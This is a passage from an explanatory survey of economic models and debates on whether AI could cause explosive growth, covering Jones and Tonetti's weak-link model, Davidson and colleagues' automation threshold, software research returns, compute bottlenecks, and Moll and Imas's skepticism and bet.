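In the second half of the paper, machines also take over research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti set β at 3, following Bloom and colleagues, and simulate the economy from 2020 under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

If the historical trend continues, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth accelerates, but only to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth.

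In Jones and Tonetti's model, long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can, income becomes infinite, after about two centuries according to Balsinde's summary of an earlier version of the paper. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year "via introspection". In their baseline, the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years.

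That 19% is very fragile. It comes from the formula

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures the strength of the whole feedback loop. The March version has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year. With Φ at 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and with Φ above 1 it would explode. If population stopped growing, as demographers expect, the formula would give zero. In January, Φ was above 1. So in two months of revisions the baseline crossed the line between explosion and no explosion, while the extra income in 2060 moved only from 19% to 13%. The model's forecast for the next few decades is much less sensitive than its forecast of where growth ends up.

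In the second simulation, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task.

Jones and Tonetti call this explosion "notably slow". A simpler version of the equations, without the gradual removal of weak links, would reach infinity in 23 years instead of about 40. But growth of nearly 10% in 2040 in their simulation is still fast, and is about the rate that Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely on that timescale. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so an economy that began to behave this way only in the late 2020s would explode correspondingly later.

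In slides Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the faster case, now labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere", is 13.0%, up from 9.6% in the March version. Growth rates in the slower case rose by only 0.1 percentage points. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique from July, also gives 13% for 2040 and reports that σ is now 0.2. A lower σ should by itself slow growth, so other parts of the calibration must have changed as well.

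### Jones's essay for economists in general

Charles Jones's essay "A.I. and Our Economic Future", in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, a journal for economists in all fields, makes the weak-link argument with very little mathematics. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones notes that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

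In one of the essay's illustrations, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, counted as half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The March paper put cognitive work at a third of GDP and found almost the same gain. The essay's larger share raises the gain, but its lower σ reduces it by about as much, as the table above shows for a share of one third with σ = 0.3 and a share of one half with σ = 0.2.

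Jones does not use the argument to dismiss AI. He calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2025) said that a career studying America's steady 2% growth had biased him towards pessimism. He was nevertheless persuaded that AI would change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. In the May slides, he expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

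His third point is that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. In the equation, a loss in one task changes total output more than a gain does. With ten equally important tasks and a σ of 0.5, doubling the output of one task raises total output by about 5%, while halving it lowers the total by 9% and eliminating it lowers the total to zero. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory would need to break only one link. An economist can therefore expect slow growth from AI and still worry about its near-term risks.

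### What the critics say is missing

Coey, responding to the January version, thought the paper would become a standard reference on past automation but would not make AI optimists reconsider. A growth economist would have recognized the model's building blocks ten years earlier, and little in the model is specific to AI.

One of Coey's objections is that people can aim innovation at the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. In practice, whoever removed a constraint on the whole economy would earn a fortune, so researchers should concentrate on the remaining human tasks. The model captures part of this effect, because wages rise as human work becomes scarcer, which gives firms a reason to automate more of it. But researchers in the model can't choose which task to work on. The objection is weakened by the fact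 that firms had the same incentive from 1950 to 2023, so the measured pace of automation already includes their efforts. It would be stronger if AI made it easier to solve a chosen problem.

Coey also objects that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas. In the model, research uses the economy's general output, so the same weak links hold back both GDP and invention. The March version still models research this way. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for several decades, including running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. In their model, a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows progress in algorithms, which is hard to believe. The paper is therefore much better evidence about explosive growth in GDP than about an explosion in AI capability, which would require machines to take over only the tasks in AI research. AI research may have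 weak links of its own, such as experiments and the choice of what to study, but the paper does not measure them.

Parameter values estimated from past data may not hold either. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, or help them choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti partly address this with their faster simulation, which appeared in the version dated 18 days after Coey's post. They describe their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. But the faster simulation changes only how quickly machines improve, not β or σ. It is also not clearly an upper limit, because the computer industry's record shows only how fast computers improved when people designed them.

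Coey adds that AI may help people with their weak-link tasks instead of replacing them. The model assigns each task either to a machine or to a person, so a better computer does not make a nurse more productive at her own tasks. If it did, productivity in the tasks left to people would grow faster than the assumed 0.5% a year, and the minimum rate of economic growth would be higher. Coey quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model", but has not built these changes into one.

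Bayesian Investor is willing to use Jones and Tonetti's model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The forecasts differ almost entirely because Bayesian Investor thinks robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, whereas the slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. Once machines can do all the work that growth requires, a low elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks no longer holds output back, and only physical limits such as energy remain.

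Jones and Tonetti's data on past automation end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they could hardly show a recent break in the trend. But the evidence for a break is mostly about software. Bayesian Investor relies on the growing length of computer tasks AI can complete and on early demonstrations of robot dexterity, and assumes this progress will extend to work such as rewiring a house.

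## AI that improves AI in a formal growth model

In Jones and Tonetti's model, all research draws on the same general output, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers can slow progress in algorithms. Davidson and colleagues, including Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, avoided this in an April 2026 NBER working paper by giving AI software, computer chips and general technology a research sector each. They then worked out how much of each sector's work AI would have to do before growth became self-accelerating.

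They call growth explosive as soon as it becomes superexponential, even if it is still slow. Their threshold marks the start of an acceleration, when growth of 20% or 30% a year may still be decades away.

### The technological loop and the economic loop

The model's central quantity is AI labour, the total work that AI systems can do. It is the product of the number of chips, the computing power of each chip, and the work the software gets out of each unit of computing power, so doubling all three makes AI labour eight times as large.

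In the technological loop, AI labour does part of the research on software and chips, and the resulting improvements create more AI labour. Progress in each sector also helps the other, because faster chips can run more AI researchers to improve software, and better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, some of whom design chips.

The economic loop runs through investment. AI labour makes goods and services, and it does general research that makes the rest of production more efficient. People invest part of the extra output in chips, which provide more AI labour. Earlier models in which people spend output on machine workers had a similar loop, but without a link to separate research on chips and software.

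### How much automation is enough

Growth explodes when

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of people's present tasks that AI has taken over in production (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) or general research (A). Each β measures diminishing returns to research in its sector, and 1 − α is labour's share of income.

The formula comes from giving the economy 1% more AI labour and following the effects round both loops:

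- **Production.** AI does a share fY of the work, so the effective workforce grows by fY%. Once people have built the machines to go with it, output grows by the same percentage, and so does the number of chips they can buy.
- **Software research.** Research effort rises by fS%. In Charles Jones's equation, a lasting 1% rise in effort eventually raises the level of technology by 1/β%, so software improves by fS/βS%.
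- **Chip research.** By the same reasoning, chips improve by fH/βH%.
- **General research.** Technology improves by fA/βA%. Output gains more than this because people also invest in more machines, which is why the formula divides by 1 − α.

Adding these up gives the percentage by which AI labour grows in the next round. If the total is above 1, each round is larger than the one before.

Davidson and colleagues use a βS of 1, a βH of 0.2, a βA of 3.1 and a labour share near 0.6. The weights in the table follow from these values.

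| Sector | Weight | 13.3% of tasks everywhere | 20% of chip research only | All software research only | All software research, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Automating slightly more than 13% of tasks everywhere is enough for explosive growth, and so is automating slightly more than 20% of chip research alone. Automating all software research alone puts the economy exactly on the boundary, where software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate.

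By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do far more than 13% of all tasks, but the condition starts from the tasks that people do today. It also includes only work done by AI labour, which, unlike an ordinary lathe, becomes more plentiful with every improvement in software or chips.

Two-thirds of the 13% result comes from chip research, because chips have the mildest diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues found. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note based on an earlier stage of the same mathematics, also starts from a weight of about 5. It lowers this to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up only 60% of the inputs to chip research. It then raises the weight to 6, because better chips also allow more capable AI, and lowers it to about 4, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. According to the note,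 physical limits should reduce the weight further, but it doesn't estimate by how much. The threshold for automation everywhere would be 18% with a weight of 3 and 28% with a weight of 1. The 13% figure is therefore sensitive to this weight, but the threshold stays far below full automation.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in production. The condition gives a factor of five for production and about nine for general research. They also report that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth, and that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach its singularity.

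### A singularity in six years

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. The total in the condition is then 1.33, of which software contributes 1 and the automated 5% of chip research contributes most of the rest. They matched the simulation to recent trends in AI progress but assumed the automation. They also left out weak links, so the 95% of tasks that people still do in other sectors never become a bottleneck.

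The date depends on an equation that assumes each improvement immediately helps produce the next. Ord points out that real improvements come in cycles, since a developer has to train a new system before it can do research. If a cycle never takes less than a month, six years contain at most 72 of them, and 72 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Growth could still be faster than any exponential. A true singularity would require the length of the cycles to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely.

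He also observes that AI in the model does the same work more cheaply without becoming more intelligent, and he calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could use some of its research to make itself smarter whenever that brought a greater return.

### Chess engines and the difficulty of improving software

Because the estimate of βS is exactly 1, a small error could change the conclusion about whether software could explode on its own. The simplest way to estimate β is to divide the growth of research inputs by the growth of efficiency. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year, so efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research inputs have also tripled each year,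 which gives a β of 1.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied more careful statistics to several kinds of software. Its main example is Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess engine. The paper measured Stockfish's progress from 2013 to 2024 by how much less computing power each version needed to play as well as its predecessors. Progress was fairly steady except for a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks.

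Such studies usually report the returns to research, 1/β. Software can explode on its own if this number is above 1. The table combines estimates collected by Forethought and by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column shows what each estimate would imply if AI did all software research, the number of chips stayed fixed, and software at first tripled every year.

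| Field | Returns (1/β) | β | Resulting progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 1.20 | About 40-fold in five years, and slowing |
| Value in the growth model | 1 | 1 | 243-fold in five years, at a steady rate |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 | 0.91 | Infinite after 10 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.79 | Infinite after 4.4 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.53 | Infinite after 1.9 years |

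Even in the most pessimistic row, software improves 40-fold without any more people or chips, which would matter a great deal whether or not it counts as an intelligence explosion.

The estimates are much less certain than they look. The range is 0.53 to 1.12 for chess and 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, so either field could fall on either side of the boundary. The range for language models, the most relevant case, is 1.07 to 3.21, which starts just above the boundary.

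Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as research effort. For Stockfish, it could mean the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, which lowers the estimated returns. Progress may also have come from faster computers for testing, which a count of researchers misses. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort explains the pace of progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. A βS of 1 is a reasonable middle value, but data this weak can't show which side of the boundary software is on.

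### Researchers who duplicate each other's work

If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds nothing. Growth economists allow for this with an exponent, λ. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2 to the power λ. If no work is duplicated, λ is 1 and the pace doubles. Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), sets λ at 0.4 for software, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 32%.

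Duplication does not by itself rule out an explosion, because the condition for one depends on the ratio of β to λ, and dividing the growth of inputs by the growth of efficiency measures that ratio directly. But duplication can delay an explosion considerably. *GATE* interprets the work on chess and computer vision as showing returns of about 1.25. If software at first triples each year, then with those returns it would reach infinity in the model after 4.6 years without duplication and after 11.4 years with λ at 0.4.

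The usual equation may still overstate how fast progress can be, because it lets progress become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, since they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

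The number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time depends on technology. If that technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

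Trammell still expects automated research to lead to an explosion. Automated researchers can start with identical knowledge and share complete records of their experiments, which should let them work together in much larger groups than people can. They also tend to have the same blind spots, although Trammell thinks developers could eventually make them more varied than a human team. Hardly anyone has measured these effects. One could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and see at what group size extra agents stop helping.

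### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to try out their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If software improves while the number of chips stays fixed, a growing number of AI researchers may have to wait for the same chips.

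The effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and software progress could explode without more chips only if ideas got easier to find. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

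*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI companies. It used data on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of its model gave opposite answers.

In the first version, research needs a certain amount of computing power. Computing got much cheaper over the period, while researchers did not. If companies needed the two in fixed proportions, they should have spent a growing share of their budgets on researchers. Instead they spent a growing share on computing, which implies a σ of about 2.6. In the second version, research needs experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models, and these have become more expensive. Companies still spent much more on computing, which suggests they could not use researchers in its place, and σ comes out at about zero.

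Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second version, but the data give little basis for a firm choice. They knew how computing power was divided between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, and had to assume the same division for every company and year. This could badly distort the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. A critic added that the method assumes companies could buy chips and hire people freely at market prices, whereas much of their computing power came through partnerships and they may not have been able to train new staff any faster. In later work with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive and would like companies to run experiments that give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and staff.

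Past progress in software may also have depended on ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that algorithms for the initial training of language models became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest scale. If new methods only help bigger models, software research would stall soon after developers stopped adding chips. But developers may have found such methods because they were building bigger models and had no reason to look for others. With a fixed number of chips, they would look for methods that work well with that number.

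This weakens the case for an explosion in software alone much more than the case for one that includes chips. In the full model of Davidson and colleagues, chips become better and more numerous, so computing power for experiments also grows. Forethought puts the odds that progress accelerates after full automation at about 50% for software alone, 75% if AI also improves chip technology and 90% if AI and robots also build the chips. These odds are its staff's judgments and leave out regulation and other deliberate limits. The loops that include chips also take longer because they require new factories.

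### Automation that outruns the weak links

The condition for an explosion assumes a σ of 1 between tasks, so plentiful AI labour never loses its value for want of human work. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, and at that value the 13% result disappears. If AI takes over a share a of research tasks and people move to the rest, unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort by at most

(1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ))

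With a at 13% and σ at 0.3, this is a one-time gain of 22%. The result of the six-year simulation would also be weaker, because automating 5% of chip research could raise research effort there by at most 8%, which leaves software on its own at the boundary.

Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but they find that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. In the formula, bottlenecks limit research at any given moment, but the limit rises without bound as the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling on research effort is 2.7 times the human level when AI does half the tasks, 27 times at 90% and about 720 times at 99%.

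How fast the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink depends on β. If βS is 1, research effort has to more than double each time software doubles. If σ is also 0.3, the share must fall by more than 38% with each doubling. AI labour must also grow fast enough, because automating a task is of little use without the computing power to do it.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining tasks in American business each year. At that pace, the number of remaining tasks takes 24 years to fall by 38%, whereas software that triples annually doubles in under eight months, so weak links would clearly limit growth.

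AI research may be different. Tadepalli used the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, to estimate how fast AI is taking over research tasks. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Across the 96 tasks used for the measurement, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining work with each doubling. After removing the part of the trend due to larger training runs, the figures imply that the human share falls by nearly 60% with every doubling of software efficiency, well above the 38% required.

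This calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on its length, and that 96 tasks with known solutions are a fair sample of AI research. Deciding what to study takes a researcher years to learn and has no obvious length, so the estimate is probably too favourable. But even half the measured pace would be many times faster than automation in the rest of the economy.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti |
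|---|---|---|
| Research | Separate sectors for software, chips and general technology | A single stock of ideas |
| β | 1, 0.2 and 3.1 | 3 |
| σ between tasks | 1 in the main condition | 0.3, later 0.2 |
| Pace of automation | Chosen by assumption | Fitted to American data since 1950 |
| What the model is for | Finding when growth starts to accelerate | Tracing growth over the coming decades |

Neither model refutes the other. Jones and Tonetti have evidence about the pace of automation, but none of it is specific to AI research. Davidson and colleagues treat AI research separately, but their condition can't be used to date when automation will reach any given level.

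Tadepalli also tested whether software progress could explode with a fixed number of people and chips, drawing the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. It exploded in 49% of the draws. In four out of five draws, the tighter limit was how quickly AI gets more work out of each chip, rather than the tasks left to people. Existing estimates of that speed differ about tenfold. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and a shortage for either would lower the figure.

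AI might also speed up only some kinds of software research. If a program spends half its computing time on a step that AI can improve and half on one that it can't, even perfecting the first step only doubles the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining steps.

They also roughly estimated how strong the software loop is now. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus differ by one point on this index. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Estimates by Anthropic staff of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9%, and Cunningham and colleagues think those estimates are too high. By this measure,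 the loop has at most about 60% of the strength it needs, though they believe it has been getting stronger.

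## Rapid progress in AI without rapid growth in GDP

AI could improve at an explosive pace while the economy grew by only a few per cent a year. The economists Moll and Imas expect roughly this. They say a "capabilities explosion", meaning very fast progress whether or not it feeds on itself, is already happening and will continue. But they think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline for annual economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10%, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Even their baseline is about twice the 2.2% growth of the American economy in the second quarter of 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year, well above*, 2026).

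Most of their opponents work in or near the AI industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of GDP growth of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would require only about 15% a year.

### Levels and growth rates

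Moll and Imas suggest deciding first how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.3 | × 1.8 |
| 4.7% | × 2 | × 4 |
| 10% | × 4.2 | × 17 |
| 16.6% | × 10 | × 100 |
| 30% | × 51 | × 2,600 |

Someone who expects incomes to double in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. A slow start means growth must be faster later. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling income by the fifteenth requires 6.1% a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25% a year.

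The exercise helps correct careless claims about growth rates. It is weaker as evidence, because people's sense of a plausible income comes from a lifetime of 2% growth. Moll and Imas accept that theory allows the higher rows, since growth in a textbook model explodes once machines replace labour, but they doubt that the real economy would satisfy the model's assumptions.

### Moll's bet

Moll proposed a bet on the question in August 2026 and settled the terms on X within two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against Andrew Ho's $100,000.

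MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per head is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the peak excludes a rebound from a recession. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The bettors have not put money in escrow, and they will adjust the payments for inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

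At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll's stake therefore shows only that he puts the chance below 20%, which is a weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". The other side's beliefs are harder to infer. An extra $100,000 is worth less to people whom an explosion has already made rich, so someone betting only for money would need to think the chance was somewhat above 20%. But the other side may also value the publicity.

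The bet is also narrower than the essay. Growth of 12% in 2032, or an explosion that began in 2035, would contradict what Moll and Imas wrote, but Moll would still win the bet.

### Three scenarios to 2030

Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario. Korinek, Jones and colleagues built the model for the Anthropic Institute to compare assumptions about AI, and they attach no probabilities to the scenarios (*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, 2026). In the model, the American economy grows by 2% a year without AI.

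| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI does | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Annual GDP growth | under 2.5% | about 4% | 15% |
| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | up 0.1 points | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

The task shares and the two higher unemployment rates come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The extreme scenario would come close to deciding Moll's bet. If the population grew by a third of a per cent a year, like the model's labour force, GDP growth of 15% would mean growth of about 14.6% per head. The bettors treat anything from 14.5% to 15.5% as a close call and would wait for a later official estimate.

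Much of the difference between the scenarios comes from three numbers, which Korinek and colleagues combine much as Acemoglu did:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share × share of tasks AI affects × adoption × saving per task

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a change in logarithms, equivalent to a cost reduction of about 36%.) GDP rises by more than TFP because firms need more capital to run the automated tasks. This raises the rent they pay for capital by nearly 5%, and Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1% rise in rent attracts 3% more capital. The capital stock therefore grows by about 14%, which adds roughly another five percentage points to GDP.

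Adoption matters as much as ability in this formula. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, but people use it for only 40% of the work within those tasks, so it does 12% of all work. With full adoption, the same AI would do 30%, close to its share in the extreme scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI is also better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, can do nearly all of this work on its own, and creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people.

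Even in that scenario, growth of 15% may not last long, because the share of tasks affected and the rate of adoption both follow S-shaped curves that level off, and AI never learns to do physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated what the data already show.

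### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold. The extreme scenario suggests that not all five are necessary, since growth there reaches 15% even though people still do every physical job and automated research contributes almost nothing. But the failure of any one of them could still hold growth down.

#### Fast automation across the economy

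In growth models, growth explodes when machines take over most work. For that to happen, engineers must build the machines and firms must use them. Korinek told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI nobody uses will have no economic impact. Moll and Imas also stress that AI is unlike a million new workers added to the economy. A million people would include some who can drive lorries and some who can nurse, but a system that outperforms every accountant may be no help in a warehouse.

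AI may perform individual tasks well without making a firm much more productive. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes work by Imas and co-authors in which the timing of AI's effects depends on two thresholds, one for competence at individual tasks and one for coordination within firms. If AI drafts contracts in seconds but the drafts still wait a week for approval, the client gets the contract only slightly sooner.

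The best reply is that AI that crosses the second threshold could be adopted much faster than earlier machines were. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI able to coordinate a firm could do much of the redesign itself, and new firms built around it could take customers from firms that are slow to adopt it. This argument is convincing for software and finance, where a new firm can grow quickly, but less so for hospitals and schools, where who may do the work depends on law and public budgets.

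#### Continued spending on what AI makes

Economists calculate real growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending, as Trammell explains for consumption. Baumol's cost disease lowers average growth through these weights.

Suppose people spend half their income on automated goods, whose quantity grows by 30% a year, and half on everything else, which grows by 1%. Total output initially grows by 15.5% a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, automated goods become so cheap that within nine years they make up only a tenth of spending. By then, total output has nearly doubled, but its growth has slowed to 3.9% a year.

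Moll and Imas suggest that the rest of spending could go to goods that depend on messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or a relationship with another person. Acemoglu also expects displaced workers to move into such work. In AI Frontiers' account of his argument, they go into healthcare, education and the skilled trades, where AI contributes little, and economy-wide productivity barely changes.

But those extra workers would also produce more healthcare and more repairs, so the slow sector could grow faster than 1% while they are moving. In the extreme scenario, wages outside knowledge work end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI, which is a strong incentive to retrain. The slow sector would also shrink if robots could do its physical work. The disagreement is then about how soon they will be able to, and software benchmarks are poor evidence on that.

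#### Buyers and investment

Firms will not build new capacity unless they expect to sell what it makes. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that a mass-production economy must decline once automation spreads far enough, because wage earners are also the customers. Imas raises a similar worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*

Lower wages don't reduce total income, though, because what firms save on labour goes to their owners or, through lower prices, to their customers. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, which is almost exactly what they would have received without AI. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital, and demand falls short only if they neither spend nor invest it. They might well not invest if they expected few customers for new factories, and such pessimism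 can reinforce itself. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out these effects, so it can't be used to estimate how serious they would be.

Owners could instead keep buying machines that make more machines, as long as they expected a good return. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in Epoch AI's GATE model surges more easily than expected and supports much larger investments. Governments could also tax the gains and give the revenue to people who would spend it. If governments respond, weak demand seems more likely to interrupt an explosion than to prevent one.

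#### Cyber incidents

AI that can write software can also find ways to break into it, and an attack on banks or power grids could cancel much of the output that AI had added. This is the only item listed here in which better AI directly reduces output.

A single attack would have to be enormous to change long-run growth. If it destroyed 3% of output in a year when the economy would otherwise have grown by 12%, growth would still be almost 9%, and repairs would raise it the year after. To keep growth low for a decade, attacks would have to recur or frighten firms into keeping AI away from important systems. Fear may have the larger effect, because one bad incident can change how thousands of firms behave. AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

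Many estimates of AI's benefits assume this problem away. RAND, an American research organisation, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. The second grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. The median was lower, at 2.6, because some of the simulated economies grew much faster than the rest. RAND treats the estimate as an upper bound because it assumes that developers manage to make AI that can replace people safe. Even so, an extra 3.8 points would raise an economy's growth from 2% to only 5.8%, well short of double digits.

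#### Automated research

In the Anthropic Institute's model, AI adds little to technological progress by 2030, without the explosive improvement and growth that might follow if AI takes over research. Research receives the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so an economy that is 32% larger does only 32% more research. New ideas accumulate slowly, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% larger than it would otherwise be.

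This result follows from how the model treats research. If millions of AI researchers joined the workforce, research would grow far more than GDP. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound and acknowledge that their equations cannot produce an explosion. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement, but the model includes this only as an assumption about how capable AI becomes. In another model that Korinek helped build, automating 13% of tasks is enough to produce an explosion.

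The evidence on AI research is mixed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) summarises the latest exchanges. Luis Garicano and Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit takes more resources, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the company's current acceleration. These findings are compatible, since AI can speed up research while the problems get harder. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the speed-up to outweigh the growing difficulty. He points to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and argues that AI research is similar because in both fields a machine can check its answers and practise thousands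 of times.

Even if Patel is right about AI research, other sciences may lag behind. The research scenarios EconoTimes reports range from a doubling of output in some fields to a 15-fold gain in computer science and statistics, if AI does all the nonphysical work. On Epoch AI's podcast *Economics of AI*, Trammell complained that the debate has relied too heavily on Charles Jones's model, in which only a shortage of research effort limits technology. If something else also limits technology, a huge supply of automated researchers would achieve less than that model implies.

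### What GDP leaves out

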